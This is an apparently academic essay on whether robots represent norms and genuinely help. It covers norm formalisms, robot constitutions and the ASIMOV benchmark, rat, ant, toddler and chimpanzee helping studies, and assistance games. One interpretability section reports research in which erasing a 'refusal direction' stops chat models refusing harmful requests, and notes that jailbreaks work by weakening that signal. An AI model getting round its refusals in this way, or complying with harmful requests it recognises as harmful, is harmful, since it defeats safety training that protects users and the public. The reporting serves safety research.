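On Malle and colleagues' definition, an agent represents a norm only if it knows that the community follows and demands it. The agent shows what they call "norm compliance" if it also tries to follow the norm because of those two facts. This is close to obeying a norm and requires much more than conforming to one.

Their account of what the representation contains draws on research in which they asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path. Of the norms people mentioned, 95% applied to only one scene, so a representation has to tie each norm to a context. It also has to record how strongly people insist on each norm, since English speakers distinguish conduct that is "frowned upon" from conduct that is "forbidden", and what is "suggested" from what is "required".

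Logicians might write a norm as C → 𝔻(A), meaning "if the context is C, then action A has deontic status 𝔻", where the status is prescribed, prohibited or permitted. Malle and colleagues note that the arrow of standard logic behaves badly in reasoning about duties. A conditional of that kind is true whenever its first part is false, so "if this is a funeral, tap-dancing is required" would be true at every event that is not a funeral. They prefer to relate the action and the context directly:

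N := 𝔻(A, C)

The operator 𝔻 takes a value from 0 to 1, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 means permitted and 1 means prescribed. Values in between express weaker demands. Malle and colleagues also mention a proposal to put a confidence interval around the value to reflect how prevalent the norm is.

Suppose a robot goes to a café to collect someone's coffee. Let C be "people are waiting at the counter" and A be "join the end of the line". An engineer might set 𝔻(A, C) at 0.9, with an interval from 0.85 to 0.95. In the same context, pushing in might be set at 0.05, and waiting on the left or the right of the door at 0.5. When nobody is waiting, C does not hold and the robot can go straight to the counter.

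On Malle and colleagues' account, these numbers represent the norm only if the robot knows that customers generally queue and that they expect it of one another. Watching the line gives good evidence of the habit but weaker evidence of the expectation. They compare queueing for ice cream at a beach with eating it. Both are common, but only the queueing is norm-guided. One sign of this is that people wait even though they would rather be served at once. Another is that they object when someone pushes in. Praise is little use as evidence, since nobody gets praised for standing in line.

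Now suppose the robot stops behind the last customer only because its obstacle sensor will not let it pass. It conforms to the norm without complying with it. If the café introduced numbered tickets, a robot that queued to meet people's expectations would take a ticket once it learned of the change, while this one would go on stopping behind whoever was in front. Representing norms should also help a robot handle conflicts between them. If a customer collapses and the staff call for the first-aid kit behind the counter, the robot can compare the queueing norm's demand of 0.9 with a demand of, say, 0.99 to help, and go to the front. Malle and colleagues describe an algorithm that tries to keep the total weight of violations low, with stronger norms and longer violations weighing more.

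Malle and colleagues observe that people may keep demanding something after most have stopped doing it. This can happen with a speed limit on an empty road. A robot might be certain both that the demand is strong and that few drivers comply, but a wide confidence interval would wrongly suggest that it was unsure about the demand. Two numbers, one for demand and one for compliance, would express this better than the single number.

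The word "because" raises a more serious difficulty. On this definition, a pedestrian who keeps off the ramp out of concern for wheelchair users, without thinking about what the community expects, does not show norm compliance. Yet that person could honestly explain, "I'm keeping the ramp clear so that people can get up." So an agent can fall short of Malle and colleagues' standard and still have a good reason that it can truthfully give. Their standard fits explanations that appeal to what people expect, such as "there's a queue", better than explanations that appeal to someone's need.

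### Constraints and logical rules

A designer can build a norm into a robot by limiting what the robot can do. Suppose a hospital robot has a permanent speed cap because the hospital wants nobody to rush through the wards. The cap never varies, so learning its value reduces nobody's uncertainty about anything else. It therefore carries no information and fails the information test, however well it keeps the robot slow. Nor does the cap have directive content just because it produces slow driving and the designers kept it for that reason, since a low gear would then represent a speed limit too. If the cap applies only when a sensor detects a ward, the robot has a state that represents wards, but still nothing that represents what the hospital requires there.

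A logical rule can contain much more than a speed cap. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) describes a system that turns statements such as "you should not eat in the library" into structures with separate places for the behaviour, the context and its deontic status. The system infers which norms a speaker believes in, resolves conflicts between a speaker's statements, and combines many people's testimony to estimate what a population believes. In one demonstration, the program SocialBot does not tell one user what another likes, because the second considers such disclosure impermissible. Unlike the speed cap, these structures change when people say something new, and the program uses them in planning. Arnold and colleagues' simulated shopping robot, with its explicit rule against shoplifting, is of this general kind.

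Because rules of this sort are easy to read, people may take their labels at face value. The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against this in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), criticising programmers who gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes him as saying that a researcher who does this is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". McDermott recommended calling the main loop of such a program "G0034" instead, and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding.

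The same exercise works for norms. Suppose a robot contains a rule called HELP_PERSON, which makes it approach anyone who has been standing still for a minute. If the engineers rename the rule G0034, the robot will behave exactly as before. Without its name, the rule only connects people standing still with the robot approaching them, and nobody would guess from this that the rule was about help. An Olson-style rule against eating in the library has a better claim to represent a norm, because even with every label replaced by a code, it would still respond to what people say about eating in libraries and rule out plans that involve it.

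McDermott's phrase "until proven innocent" allows that a program may deserve its name. His point is about who has to supply the evidence. Mitchell extends it to the names of tests. Programs have sometimes used statistical shortcuts to score well on benchmarks that researchers called tests of "reading comprehension" or "language understanding". A high score on a test of "safety" or "norms" is likewise a reason to check what the questions measure.

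### Written instructions for a robot's language model

In 2009 roboticists said they could not build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into a machine because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" With language models, an engineer can now write a rule in ordinary English and put it in the prompt, the text the model receives before it selects the robot's action. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call a set of such rules a robot constitution. They had AI models write constitutions from examples of things going wrong and compared these with constitutions written by people.

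To create the examples, the researchers started with ordinary photographs taken by robots and by people wearing head-mounted cameras. They used one AI model to suggest a dangerous change to the scene, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and another to edit the picture accordingly. They then used the first model to generate situations and instructions to go with the picture, along with rules that would prevent the harm. The right action depends heavily on context, since picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg may be desirable for a demolition robot but is plainly undesirable for a robot butler clearing the table. The researchers also drew on hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas.

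In the resulting benchmark, ASIMOV, a model must judge whether an instruction is undesirable or violates a constitution. The test portion has 310 contexts and 2,273 actions or instructions, with 1,140 labels supplied by people. With the best generated constitution, the model's judgements matched those of humans 84.3% of the time, a higher rate than with the human-written constitutions or no constitution. Automatically amending the rules of one generated constitution raised its score from 68.7% to 80.6%. In an example with a robot chef, the model Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected an instruction to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Its response identified a fire hazard, proposed turning the stove off first, and cited the rule about hazards that the instruction would break.

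Comparing scores with and without a constitution is a crude version of the test for use. The answers changed when the researchers changed the written rules, so the text made a difference. Sermanet and colleagues also report that a robot could effectively reject unconstitutional actions. But the benchmark score is an average, so it does not show which rule, if any, produced a particular answer. Gemini's training data surely included warnings about unattended stoves. If deleting the rule about hazards did not change Gemini's answer, the rule might have had no effect, or the rule and the training might each have been enough to produce that answer.

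Researchers could separate these possibilities with a rule that no model would have learned in training, such as "in this building, robots wait to the left of blue doors". If the robot waits on the left only when the prompt contains the rule, and waits on the right when "left" is changed to "right", then the written rule guides it. This would be harder to show for a rule like "do not block kerb ramps", because a model may follow it even when the prompt leaves it out.

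The benchmark also measures something a little different from a norm in Malle and colleagues' sense. It checks whether a model agrees with people about which instructions are undesirable. People may find it undesirable to put a soft toy on a hot stove without thinking of any community demand. However, the study casts doubt on Malle and colleagues' 2019 view that artificial agents could not recognise the relations that define a social context. A model that can distinguish a butler's table from a demolition site, and adjust its verdict on a chainsaw accordingly, can partly recognise those relations.

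### Norms in learned states

A robot may also acquire something like a norm in training, with no rule in its code or prompt. In 2019 Malle and colleagues argued that, apart from a few algorithms designed to learn explicit norms, the learning methods they had reviewed produced only behaviour that matched human patterns or sanctions. A robot trained this way could not express what it had learned or recognise a conflict between two norms. If it learned from watching what most people in a classroom do, it would classify the teacher as breaking the rules. Language models can state norms and discuss conflicts between them, so the argument no longer applies to all machine learning. It is still a fair objection to a robot that has learned only which movements earn a high score.

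For a network that learns from data, the evidence has to come from its internal activity, but probes of that activity can mislead. Millière and Buckner describe experiments by Levinstein and Herrmann, who tested probes that supposedly detected whether a language model represented a sentence as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the sentences they had been trained on, apparently because they had picked up something that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences. McDermott's warning applies here, since the name "truth probe" described what the probes were hoped to detect.

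Detecting a state in a network doesn't show that the network relies on it, but altering the state can. In an experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, researchers erased information about singular and plural from a language model's activity, and the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. In another, researchers trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that they could read the position on the board from its internal activity. When they altered that activity so that one square appeared to hold the other player's piece, the network began predicting moves that would be legal on the altered board. Random damage is unlikely to have produced predictions that fit the altered board.

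Similar experiments have looked for states related to harm. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 openly available chat models with up to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). In each model, they compared the internal activity produced by harmful and harmless requests. From the difference, they found a single pattern of activity, called a direction, that can be stronger or weaker and that controlled refusal. Erasing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse even harmless ones.

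The results would be the same whether the direction represented a norm against assisting with harm or was just a switch that produced refusals. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues addressed this in 2025 by finding a separate direction for harmfulness. Strengthening it led models to treat harmless requests as harmful, whereas strengthening the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgement of whether the request was harmful. They also found that some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, worked by weakening the refusal signal without much changing the model's internal assessment of harm.

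In Shea's terms, the harmfulness state looks descriptive and the refusal state looks directive. Together they come closer to a norm than either does alone, since the first represents a request as harmful and the second produces the fitting response. Adding a pattern shows that it can cause a refusal, though perhaps by a route the model seldom uses. If refusals stop when the pattern is removed, that is better evidence that the model normally depends on it.

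Even a clean intervention doesn't settle what a state represents. Millière and Buckner argue that a state can be correct or incorrect only relative to a function, which could come from a history of selection or perhaps from a designer's intention. Developers train chat models on people's preferences, partly to make them harmless, so a harmfulness state could plausibly have acquired the function of tracking harm. It could also have acquired the function of tracking whatever the people who judged the answers disliked. Researchers could try to tell these apart by testing the state on requests that sound offensive but would hurt nobody, and on polite requests that would do real damage.

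None of this yet shows a norm representation by Malle and colleagues' standard, because a state that tracks harm need not include anything about what a community demands. A better test would use a norm that differs between places, such as taking off one's shoes indoors. Researchers could look for a state that changes when the model learns that the people in a house expect shoes off, then alter that state and see whether a robot controlled by the model stops at the door. They would also have to check that the robot did not stop for another reason, such as the alteration causing the model to represent the floor as wet. The experiments on refusal tested chat models on written requests, so they do not show whether the same states would affect a robot's movements.

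### Idle and mislabelled representations

Accounts differ on whether a representation can be idle. By Harding's criteria, a rule about ramps in a file that no program opens fails the test for use, so it isn't a representation for the robot, although engineers can read it. Malle and colleagues' definition allows a norm representation to have no effect on conduct. For example, someone who pushes into a queue usually knows that people queue and expect others to, and may use that knowledge to choose a moment when nobody is looking.

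Harding's test also concerns use in a particular task, so it can be applied separately to conversation and driving in the case of the robot that discusses ramps while blocking one. The robot's language model may well represent the norm for conversation. If engineers altered the relevant state, its answers about ramps would change in a fitting way, but the robot would still block the ramp. It would therefore have a representation of the norm that did not guide its driving. The jailbroken chat models are similar because they still register the harm in a request that they fulfil.

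A robot can correctly explain an action by citing a norm only if its representation of that norm helped cause the action. Having the representation somewhere in its architecture is not enough. If a robot stopped because its battery was low, "I stopped to keep the ramp clear" is false, even if the robot represents the ramp norm accurately and would have acted on it a metre further on.

The name given to a component matters even less. A component called HELP that maximises the number of objects a robot hands over does not support a claim about helping. A state that nobody has named could register that someone needs the ramp, move the robot out of the way, and change when the local rule changes. An engineer who found that state would have good grounds for letting the robot say why it moved, even if she gave the state an arbitrary label such as G0034.

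## What counts as helping

Even when an engineer has found the state that made a robot move out of a wheelchair user's way, it may be unclear whether the robot was helping. People use "helping" to mean at least four things, some of which require much more of the helper than others.

### Four senses of "help"

A crutch helps someone with a broken ankle to walk, and so would a fallen branch of the right length. Both help by effect, which means only that they make things better for someone. Nothing has to happen inside the helper. An animal can also help by effect while it pursues something else, such as food. *Robotic animals as new tools in rodent neuroscience research* gives the example of the cleaner fish, which benefits other fish by eating their parasites and dead tissue.

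The crutch, unlike the branch, also helps by function, because its maker shaped it to carry a person's weight. Natural selection or training can give a helper such a function too. Helping by function requires that some part of the helper exist because it benefits someone, but the helper doesn't have to register who that is or what they need.

Suppose a shop assistant sees a customer struggling to put on a pair of shoes and fetches a larger pair for that reason. She helps by aim, because her goal depends on the customer's. If the customer had been trying to take the shoes off, she would have done something else. She therefore needs an internal state that registers what the customer is trying to do and shapes what she does. She does not have to like the customer, and her motive may be to earn a commission.

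To help from concern, the helper must care about the other person's welfare for its own sake. *Does Sympathy Motivate Prosocial Behaviour in Great Apes?* distinguishes empathy, feeling with someone, from sympathy, feeling for them. Concern is closer to sympathy, since an aeroplane passenger who catches a neighbour's panic may only want to move away rather than help.

"Trying" refers to an aim, so "I'm just trying to help" must mean at least helping by aim. A robot that was built to be useful but has no such aim would be entitled only to the weaker claim "I'm designed to help".

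### Helping by aim is not following a norm

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz write of a norm of helping, but a helper can act on another's goal without any such norm. A burglar's accomplice who holds the ladder is helping, though no norm requires him to. A person can also follow a norm of helping without acting on another's goal. If a theatre tells its ushers to offer an arm to every visitor with grey hair, an usher who does this because it is expected follows a norm of helping, yet may never notice whether a particular visitor is having trouble with the stairs.

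Child development also gives a reason to separate helping from following norms. Warneken and Tomasello (2009) argue in *Varieties of altruism in children and chimpanzees* that children begin to help soon after their first birthday, but that social norms start to shape whom and how they help only in the preschool years. They think chimpanzees help too, but find no good evidence that chimpanzees have social norms of any kind.

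If a robot says "I'm just trying to help" to report an aim, the sentence could be true even if the robot has no representation of a norm of helping. The robot would still need some representation of what the other person is trying to do or needs. Engineers who search a robot for a rule about helping may therefore be looking for the wrong thing.

### Ants that bite the thread

Ants of the species *Cataglyphis cursor* dig out nestmates when sand collapses on them. In *Ants, Cataglyphis cursor, Use Precisely Directed Rescue Behavior to Free Entrapped Relatives*, Nowbahari, Scohier and colleagues (2009) recreated this in the laboratory. They looped nylon thread around an ant's waist, fastened it to a disc of filter paper and buried the disc, leaving the ant's head and thorax above the sand. They then filmed five other ants for seven minutes. The snare held an active nestmate, an ant from another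 colony, an ant of another species, a cricket larva, a nestmate chilled until it stopped moving, or nothing. The researchers tested each of these six conditions nine times.

The ants attempted a rescue in all nine tests with an active nestmate and in none of the other 45. They dug, carried sand away, pulled the captive's limbs and bit the thread. They threatened the strangers and the cricket, and they ignored the chilled nestmate.

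A simple alarm signal could explain much of this. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of ant rescue, describes a species that digs mainly in response to carbon dioxide from buried ants. An ant that digs towards carbon dioxide need not recognize that another ant is stuck. The chilled nestmate fits this explanation because it was as trapped as the active one but presumably gave no signal. Nowbahari and colleagues accept that a chemical call might trigger digging and pulling, but they do not see how it could direct an ant's bites to the thread. *Do They Know What They Are Doing?* likewise says many studies suggest that rescuers identify exactly what restrains the victim.

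The bites are good evidence that the ants respond to the obstacle, but weaker evidence that they aim to help, because an ant might bite any strange object that touches a nestmate giving off the alarm. If rescuers bit the thread holding the captive but not a second thread that only touched the captive, that would be evidence against this simpler explanation.

These ants clearly help in the functional sense, because nestmates in this species are the offspring of one queen, and an inherited tendency to free them helps to preserve copies of itself. Biologists require little more than this to call a behaviour rescue. *Transcriptional predictors of rescue behaviour in ants* lists four criteria: the victim is in immediate danger, the response suits the situation, the helper risks or loses something by acting, and the helper gains no direct benefit. An ant could meet all four without any idea of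 what its nestmate needs.

### Rats that open the door

In *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) put a rat in an arena with a cagemate shut in a plastic tube. The free rat could open the tube by tipping its door over, and had one session a day for 12 days to learn how. Of 30 rats, 23 began opening the door regularly, after about a week on average. Only 5 of 40 control rats did so. For these rats, the tube was empty, held a toy rat, or was empty while a cagemate sat behind a screen.

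The free rat might just want company. To check this, the researchers reused nine rats from the first experiment and changed the apparatus so that the trapped rat escaped into a separate space. The nine kept opening the door for a cagemate but eventually stopped opening it when the tube was empty. In another test, one tube held a cagemate and a second held five chocolate chips. The free rats opened both about equally fast and left some chocolate for the other rat in about half the trials.

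Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues think empathy is the likely motive, but their most economical explanation is that the rats act to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". It matters whose distress they act to end, because a rat that wants to stop an unpleasant noise or smell has a goal that does not depend on the other rat's goal, much as a person might feed a neighbour's barking dog to get some sleep.

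Alan Silberberg and others have questioned whether the trapped rats were distressed at all. In *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* (Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues, 2024), a team that included Silberberg locked male rats in the same model of tube for most of each of four 20-minute sessions. In a fifth session the rats could move freely, and they spent more time in and near the tube than expected by chance. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which rats pressed a lever to get back into a tube that had confined them for ten minutes. The team concludes that confinement in the tube does not seem to distress rats, and that a rat may open the door to gain company or to use the tube itself.

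These results are stronger evidence against concern for a suffering companion than against helping by aim. A trapped rat might want to get out of a tube that it would happily enter later, just as a person locked in a library might bang on the door. But Nugroho and colleagues also object that, in two earlier studies, inexperienced rats did not keep opening the door when doing so released the trapped rat farther away from them. The nine rats in the separation test had first learned to open the door when this brought them company, so they may have been repeating a habit. *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* supports that worry, since after a run of trials with a trapped rat, its rats continued to open the box when it was empty.

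In *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026) used a clear, perforated divider from the first session on to separate the free rat from the space into which the trapped rat escaped. Five of eight rats learned to free a cagemate, four of eight freed a stranger of an unfamiliar strain, and none of eight opened an empty tube. In a larger group, 31 of 56 freed the other rat. When the researchers suppressed activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain's reward system, the rats became less sociable but did not stop freeing others.

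This is the best evidence so far that the wish for company is not the whole explanation, though the rats could still smell each other through the perforations. It does not show whether the free rat responds to what the trapped rat is trying to do or only to its agitation. A useful comparison would be a rat that has settled in the tube voluntarily and is not trying to leave. *Animal empathy reconsidered* treats it as an open question whether the free rat acts from empathy or a desire for contact.

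### Toddlers, chimpanzees and dropped objects

Experiments with toddlers have varied the other person's goal more directly. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) tested 24 children aged 18 months in ten situations. In one, a man dropped a marker and tried unsuccessfully to reach it. In the control version, he deliberately threw it on the floor. In another situation, he bumped into the closed doors of a cabinet while trying to put magazines inside or, in the control, while trying to lift them on top. Each child saw five situations as problems and the other five as controls, so 12 children faced each version of each task.

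The children did the useful thing more often in the problem version than in the control in six of the ten tasks, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. They usually acted within ten seconds, before the man looked at them or mentioned his difficulty, and he gave them no reward or praise. A child who just enjoyed fetching things would have fetched the thrown marker as readily as the dropped one, so the difference between the two versions is evidence that the children aimed to help.

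Some psychologists think toddlers are joining in a familiar social routine instead. *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?* found that preschoolers favoured people in greater need, but children of a year and a half did not. It also cites evidence that 14-month-olds hand over only what an adult is reaching for at that moment, while two-year-olds can go by what the adult reached for earlier. In another study it cites, infants helped far less without first passing objects back and forth with the experimenter. A game of passing things to an outstretched hand would explain well why toddlers hand over the marker, but it would explain less well why they open a cabinet for a man with his hands full.

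The toddlers' motives are harder to establish than their aims. *Happily Unhelpful* surveyed more than 500 participants about children aged one to four, and found that fun and praise were the main early motives for joining in with chores, with caring becoming more prominent later. *Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* stresses the role of caregivers' encouragement and praise. Warneken and Tomasello report in their 2009 review that rewarding 20-month-olds for helping made them help less once the rewards stopped, which suggests that they had not been helping for rewards. But a child who fetches a marker for a man because she enjoys fetching things people want still has a goal that depends on his, so her aim makes the act helping whether or not she cares about him.

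She does not need a theory of his mind either. Roessler and Perner (2015), in *Pro-social cognition*, suggest that toddlers understand practical reasons, or considerations that count in favour of doing something, and think of other people's goals in the same way as their own. The child may see that there is a reason to get the marker off the floor without thinking about the man's desires at all. If this is right, helping by aim requires less understanding than one might suppose, and doubts about whether a robot understands the concept of help would not by themselves show that it cannot help in this way.

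Chimpanzees are a more disputed case. Warneken and Tomasello gave the same kinds of task to three young, human-raised chimpanzees. Given up to 13 chances to retrieve an object, the three fetched it 5, 10 and 9 times when their caretaker was reaching for it, and 0, 3 and 0 times in the controls. They did not help reliably in the other kinds of task, perhaps because an outstretched arm makes a goal unusually obvious. They had also received rewards for handing over objects they were already holding.

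In *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007) tested 36 chimpanzees with a person they barely knew, alongside 36 toddlers. Among those who saw the person reach for an object, 12 of 18 chimpanzees and 16 of 18 toddlers handed it over at least once. Offering a reward made no difference to either species. In another experiment, nine chimpanzees could release a chain that held a door shut. They released it more often when another chimpanzee wanted food behind that door than when the food was behind a different one. Between the first two trials and the last two, the release rate rose from 67% to 89% when releasing the chain was useful and fell from 56% to 39% when it was not.

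Tennie, Jensen and Call (2016), in *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*, argue that such results may be by-products of the apparatus, because chimpanzees like to operate things. In their study, the same action released food to a partner in one group and kept food from the partner in another. The chimpanzees acted about as readily either way. Melis, Engelmann and Warneken (2018), in *Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct*, reply that it is unclear whether the animals understood this apparatus. Jensen, Tennie and Call (2018), in *Reply to 'Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct'*, concede that this might be true of their first experiment but not of the second. Nolte and Call (2021), in *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos*, gave chimpanzees the chance to pass a tool to a companion who needed it. Only one did, a mother who passed a tool to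 her daughter twice.

The by-product explanation does not easily account for the chain result, since the same chain was available to play with in both conditions. But the sample was only nine animals, and the companion sometimes wandered to the wrong door in the controls. Chimpanzees probably help on purpose in some settings, though much less reliably than children.

### The "ethical zombie"

Researchers have to guess at the mechanism behind an animal's behaviour, but they can know a robot's mechanism in detail and still disagree about whether to call what it does helping. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, built a small robot to keep others from falling into a hole. In a post for Robohub (2014), he describes its "Consequence Engine", an internal simulation of the robot and its surroundings that predicts the results of the robot's actions and those of others.

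Another robot, standing in for a person, heads towards the hole. The simulation might predict that going left would take Winfield's robot to its destination, and that going right would block the other robot's path. According to Elektor's *Professor Alan Winfield*, a rule then puts saving the stand-in ahead of every other action, even when that is worse for the robot itself.

The robot succeeded at first, but when the researchers sent two stand-ins towards the hole at once, it only sometimes saved one and occasionally both. In 14 of 33 trials it took so long to settle on a course that both fell in, according to a New Scientist report quoted by Gizmodo. A fence would have saved them all, but a fence helps only by function, whereas this robot moved because of what it predicted would happen to someone else. Its failures also show why the effect alone is a poor guide to what counts as helping,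 since the robot was running the same rescue program when both stand-ins fell.

Winfield calls the machine an "ethical zombie". The World Economic Forum's *How to build an ethical robot* (2016) quotes him as saying that it behaves ethically "not because it chooses to but because it's programmed to do so". A machine can help by aim without choosing to, and a toddler who picks up a marker within five seconds has probably not weighed the alternatives either. The bigger problem is that the robot represents where the stand-in is going but not what the stand-in is trying to do. If a repair robot had to enter the hole to do its job, Winfield's robot would presumably block it unless someone changed the rule.

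Someone who grabs a child at the edge of a pond acts against what the child is trying to do, and surely helps. Helping by aim should therefore include acting on what another needs, as well as on what they are trying to achieve. Winfield's robot can then count as helping in a narrow sense, since its movements depend on another's danger, though Winfield supplied the judgement that falling into the hole is bad for the other. Science News Explores' *Teaching robots right from wrong* reports that getting a robot to notice danger can be harder than programming the ethical choice. Winfield's robot had only one kind of danger to notice.

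### A helper's utility

Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, give helping by aim a mathematical form. Their helper, *j*, gains when another agent, *i*, does well:

R_j = ρ × E[R_i] − c

Here E[R_i] is the reward that *j* expects *i* to receive, given *j*'s model of *i*'s goals and plans, c is the cost of *j*'s action, and ρ sets how much *i*'s reward counts for *j*. A positive ρ makes *j* a helper, and a negative ρ a hinderer.

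Suppose a small agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a flower and has an even chance of getting there alone. A large agent could push it all the way, but this would reduce the large agent's own reward by 0.2. The push raises the small agent's expected reward by 0.5, so it is worth 0.5ρ − 0.2 to the large agent, where ρ is the weight the large agent gives to the small agent's reward. The large agent pushes if ρ is 1, because the push is then worth 0.3, but stays where it is if ρ is 0.2, because the push is then worth −0.1. If the small agent wanted to reach a tree instead, pushing it to the flower would bring the large agent no reward.

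Ullman and colleagues tested whether people judge helping in this way. They made 96 clips by cutting each of 24 scenarios at four points. The clips showed two agents moving in a maze that contained a flower, a tree and sometimes a boulder. After each clip, 20 adults judged whether the large agent wanted the flower, wanted the tree, was helping or was hindering. Ullman and colleagues compared these judgements with their model and with another that used only visual cues, such as the agents' distances from each other and from the objects.

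The model's correlation with people's judgements of helping was 0.86, and the cue model's was 0.67. When the researchers fitted the cue model to scenarios without a boulder and tested it on scenarios with one, its overall correlation was only 0.42. Pushing someone along looks different from clearing a boulder out of their way, but both serve that person's goal. People readily see minds in moving shapes, so the experiment shows how they apply the idea of helping, not whether anything in the maze helped.

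People's judgments differed from the model's in one scenario, where the large agent pushed the small one towards a flower that it had nearly reached anyway. Viewers took this as strong evidence of helping, but it was not strong evidence under the model, because a helper could have saved itself the effort. Ullman and colleagues mention another limitation. People often help with a goal they think is very unlikely to succeed, but the model allows help only when it has some chance of working. Someone who spends an evening searching a beach for a stranger's lost ring does not fit the model well.

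The model also shows that knowing what someone wants is not enough for helping, because a hinderer needs the same knowledge to work against them.

### Tea, coffee and asking

Ullman's helper has to infer what the other agent wants, but the formula does not describe how a robot and a person might work this out together. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) does, by treating assistance as a game in which both receive the same payoff. Only the person knows what determines the payoff, though both know how likely each possibility is. The robot does well only if the person gets what they want, so it has an incentive to learn what that is, and the person has an incentive to teach it. Researchers now call this an assistance game. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the two taking turns, with the robot revising its beliefs as it observes what the person does.

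A very small version has a robot deciding what drink to bring. The person wants tea with probability 0.7 and coffee with probability 0.3. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong one is worth −1, and asking costs 0.1 because it interrupts. If the person always answers accurately, the options have these expected values:

- Bring tea: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4
- Bring coffee: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4
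- Ask, then bring the right drink: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

The robot asks. If it has watched the person choose tea on many mornings and now puts the probability of tea at 0.99, bringing tea is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Asking is worth only 0.9, so the robot brings tea without asking. In general, bringing tea is worth 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the person wants tea, so the robot stops asking once p is above 0.95.

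Whether the robot should ask also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the person has just started a medicine that makes tea dangerous on the rare days they want coffee, so that wrongly bringing tea is worth −10. If the probability that they want tea is 0.99, bringing it is now worth 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89, and the robot asks again.

Another robot brings tea at ten o'clock every morning. It is right seven times in ten, so on average it is worth 0.4 to the person, and its makers may have built it for this purpose. It helps by function and, on most days, by effect. If the person nearly always wants tea, the two robots might behave identically for months, until the person asks for coffee and only the other robot brings it.

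### When the need changes

The difference between these robots suggests a way to test for helping by aim, which is to change what the other person needs, keep everything else as similar as possible, and see whether the behaviour changes to suit. This resembles the condition for guidance by a norm, with the person's need in place of the norm. Comparing dropped markers with thrown ones was a test of this kind. The robot that returns walking sticks would fail if someone deliberately laid a stick on the floor and the robot pressed it back into their hand.

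To test whether a robot helps, an experimenter has to vary the need separately from its usual signs. A robot that brings coffee whenever its microphone picks up the word "coffee" would pass the simplest version of the test, but it would also bring a cup to someone who said "no more coffee, please". The robot's behaviour must change in a way that serves the need, since a pickpocket responds to what other people are trying to do without helping them. Any robot that passes will pass only for certain needs. A tea robot that responds perfectly to its owner's taste in drinks may keep going when its owner falls over, and could then be said to help with drinks but not with falls.

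It also matters whose need the experimenter changes. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) consider a robot that acts for several people who want different things. They point out that results from voting theory apply, and that people may have an incentive to mislead the robot about their preferences. A delivery robot on a pavement poses a more basic problem, because its calculations may not include bystanders. It might respond well to the needs of a student waiting for lunch but not respond at all to those of a wheelchair user whose way it is blocking. If the robot then said "I'm just trying to help", this would be true of the student, but the wheelchair user would probably think it meant her.

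Unwanted help is harder to detect with this test. A stranger who sees a wheelchair user heading for a ramp and starts pushing has read her goal correctly, and would have pushed in another direction if she had been going elsewhere, but she may still want him to let go. An assistance game can account for this only if its designer includes her wish to manage alone in the payoff. In the drinks example, the only possibilities are tea and coffee, so the robot cannot learn that the person would rather get up and make the tea. The penalty for asking is 0.1 however often the robot asks, although someone who wants to be left in peace may mind the question more than the wrong drink.

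The test also does not require concern for the person being helped. A swindler who befriends a rich widow may notice her needs sooner than her children do, and will adjust to every change in them until she signs over her money. The drinks robot has no such hidden plan, but it is attentive because of a payoff its designers wrote, and it would calculate in the same way if nothing mattered to it. Ullman and colleagues put "cares" in quotation marks when they explain ρ. The robot's aim is still real, just as the shop assistant's is when she works for commission. A robot that passed the test could truthfully say it was trying to get someone the drink they wanted, but this would give the listener no reason to think it was kind.

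## Literal and as-if descriptions of robots

Few people who meet a robot on a pavement can test it in this way. A passer-by who says "the robot is helping her across" may have watched it for five seconds, and may mean no more than a driver who says the car doesn't want to start. According to Step 1 of the argument, anyone who explains a robot's behaviour by citing a norm or a good purpose is making a claim about what guided the robot. Whether they are depends on what people mean when they describe machines in words made for people. Their descriptions might be literally true, useful but untrue, or mistaken.

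### Descriptions that predict

*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy 1979) makes an early case for taking such words literally. McCarthy holds that it is legitimate to ascribe a belief or an intention to a machine when doing so gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. His simplest example is a thermostat, to which he ascribes only three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or all right) and the goal that the room should be all right. He adds that the thermostat can believe the room is too cold without understanding the concept "too cold", because the structure of that sentence belongs to human language and not to the thermostat. If he is right, a robot could try to help someone without a concept of help.

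McCarthy concedes that we can understand a thermostat without mentioning beliefs. Ascribing beliefs is more useful for complicated machines. When a shared computer refuses to run someone's program, a technician might suspect that the system believes the user's quota has run out, and can test this without knowing much about the code. Simulating the whole computer to find the fault could be a billion times too slow.

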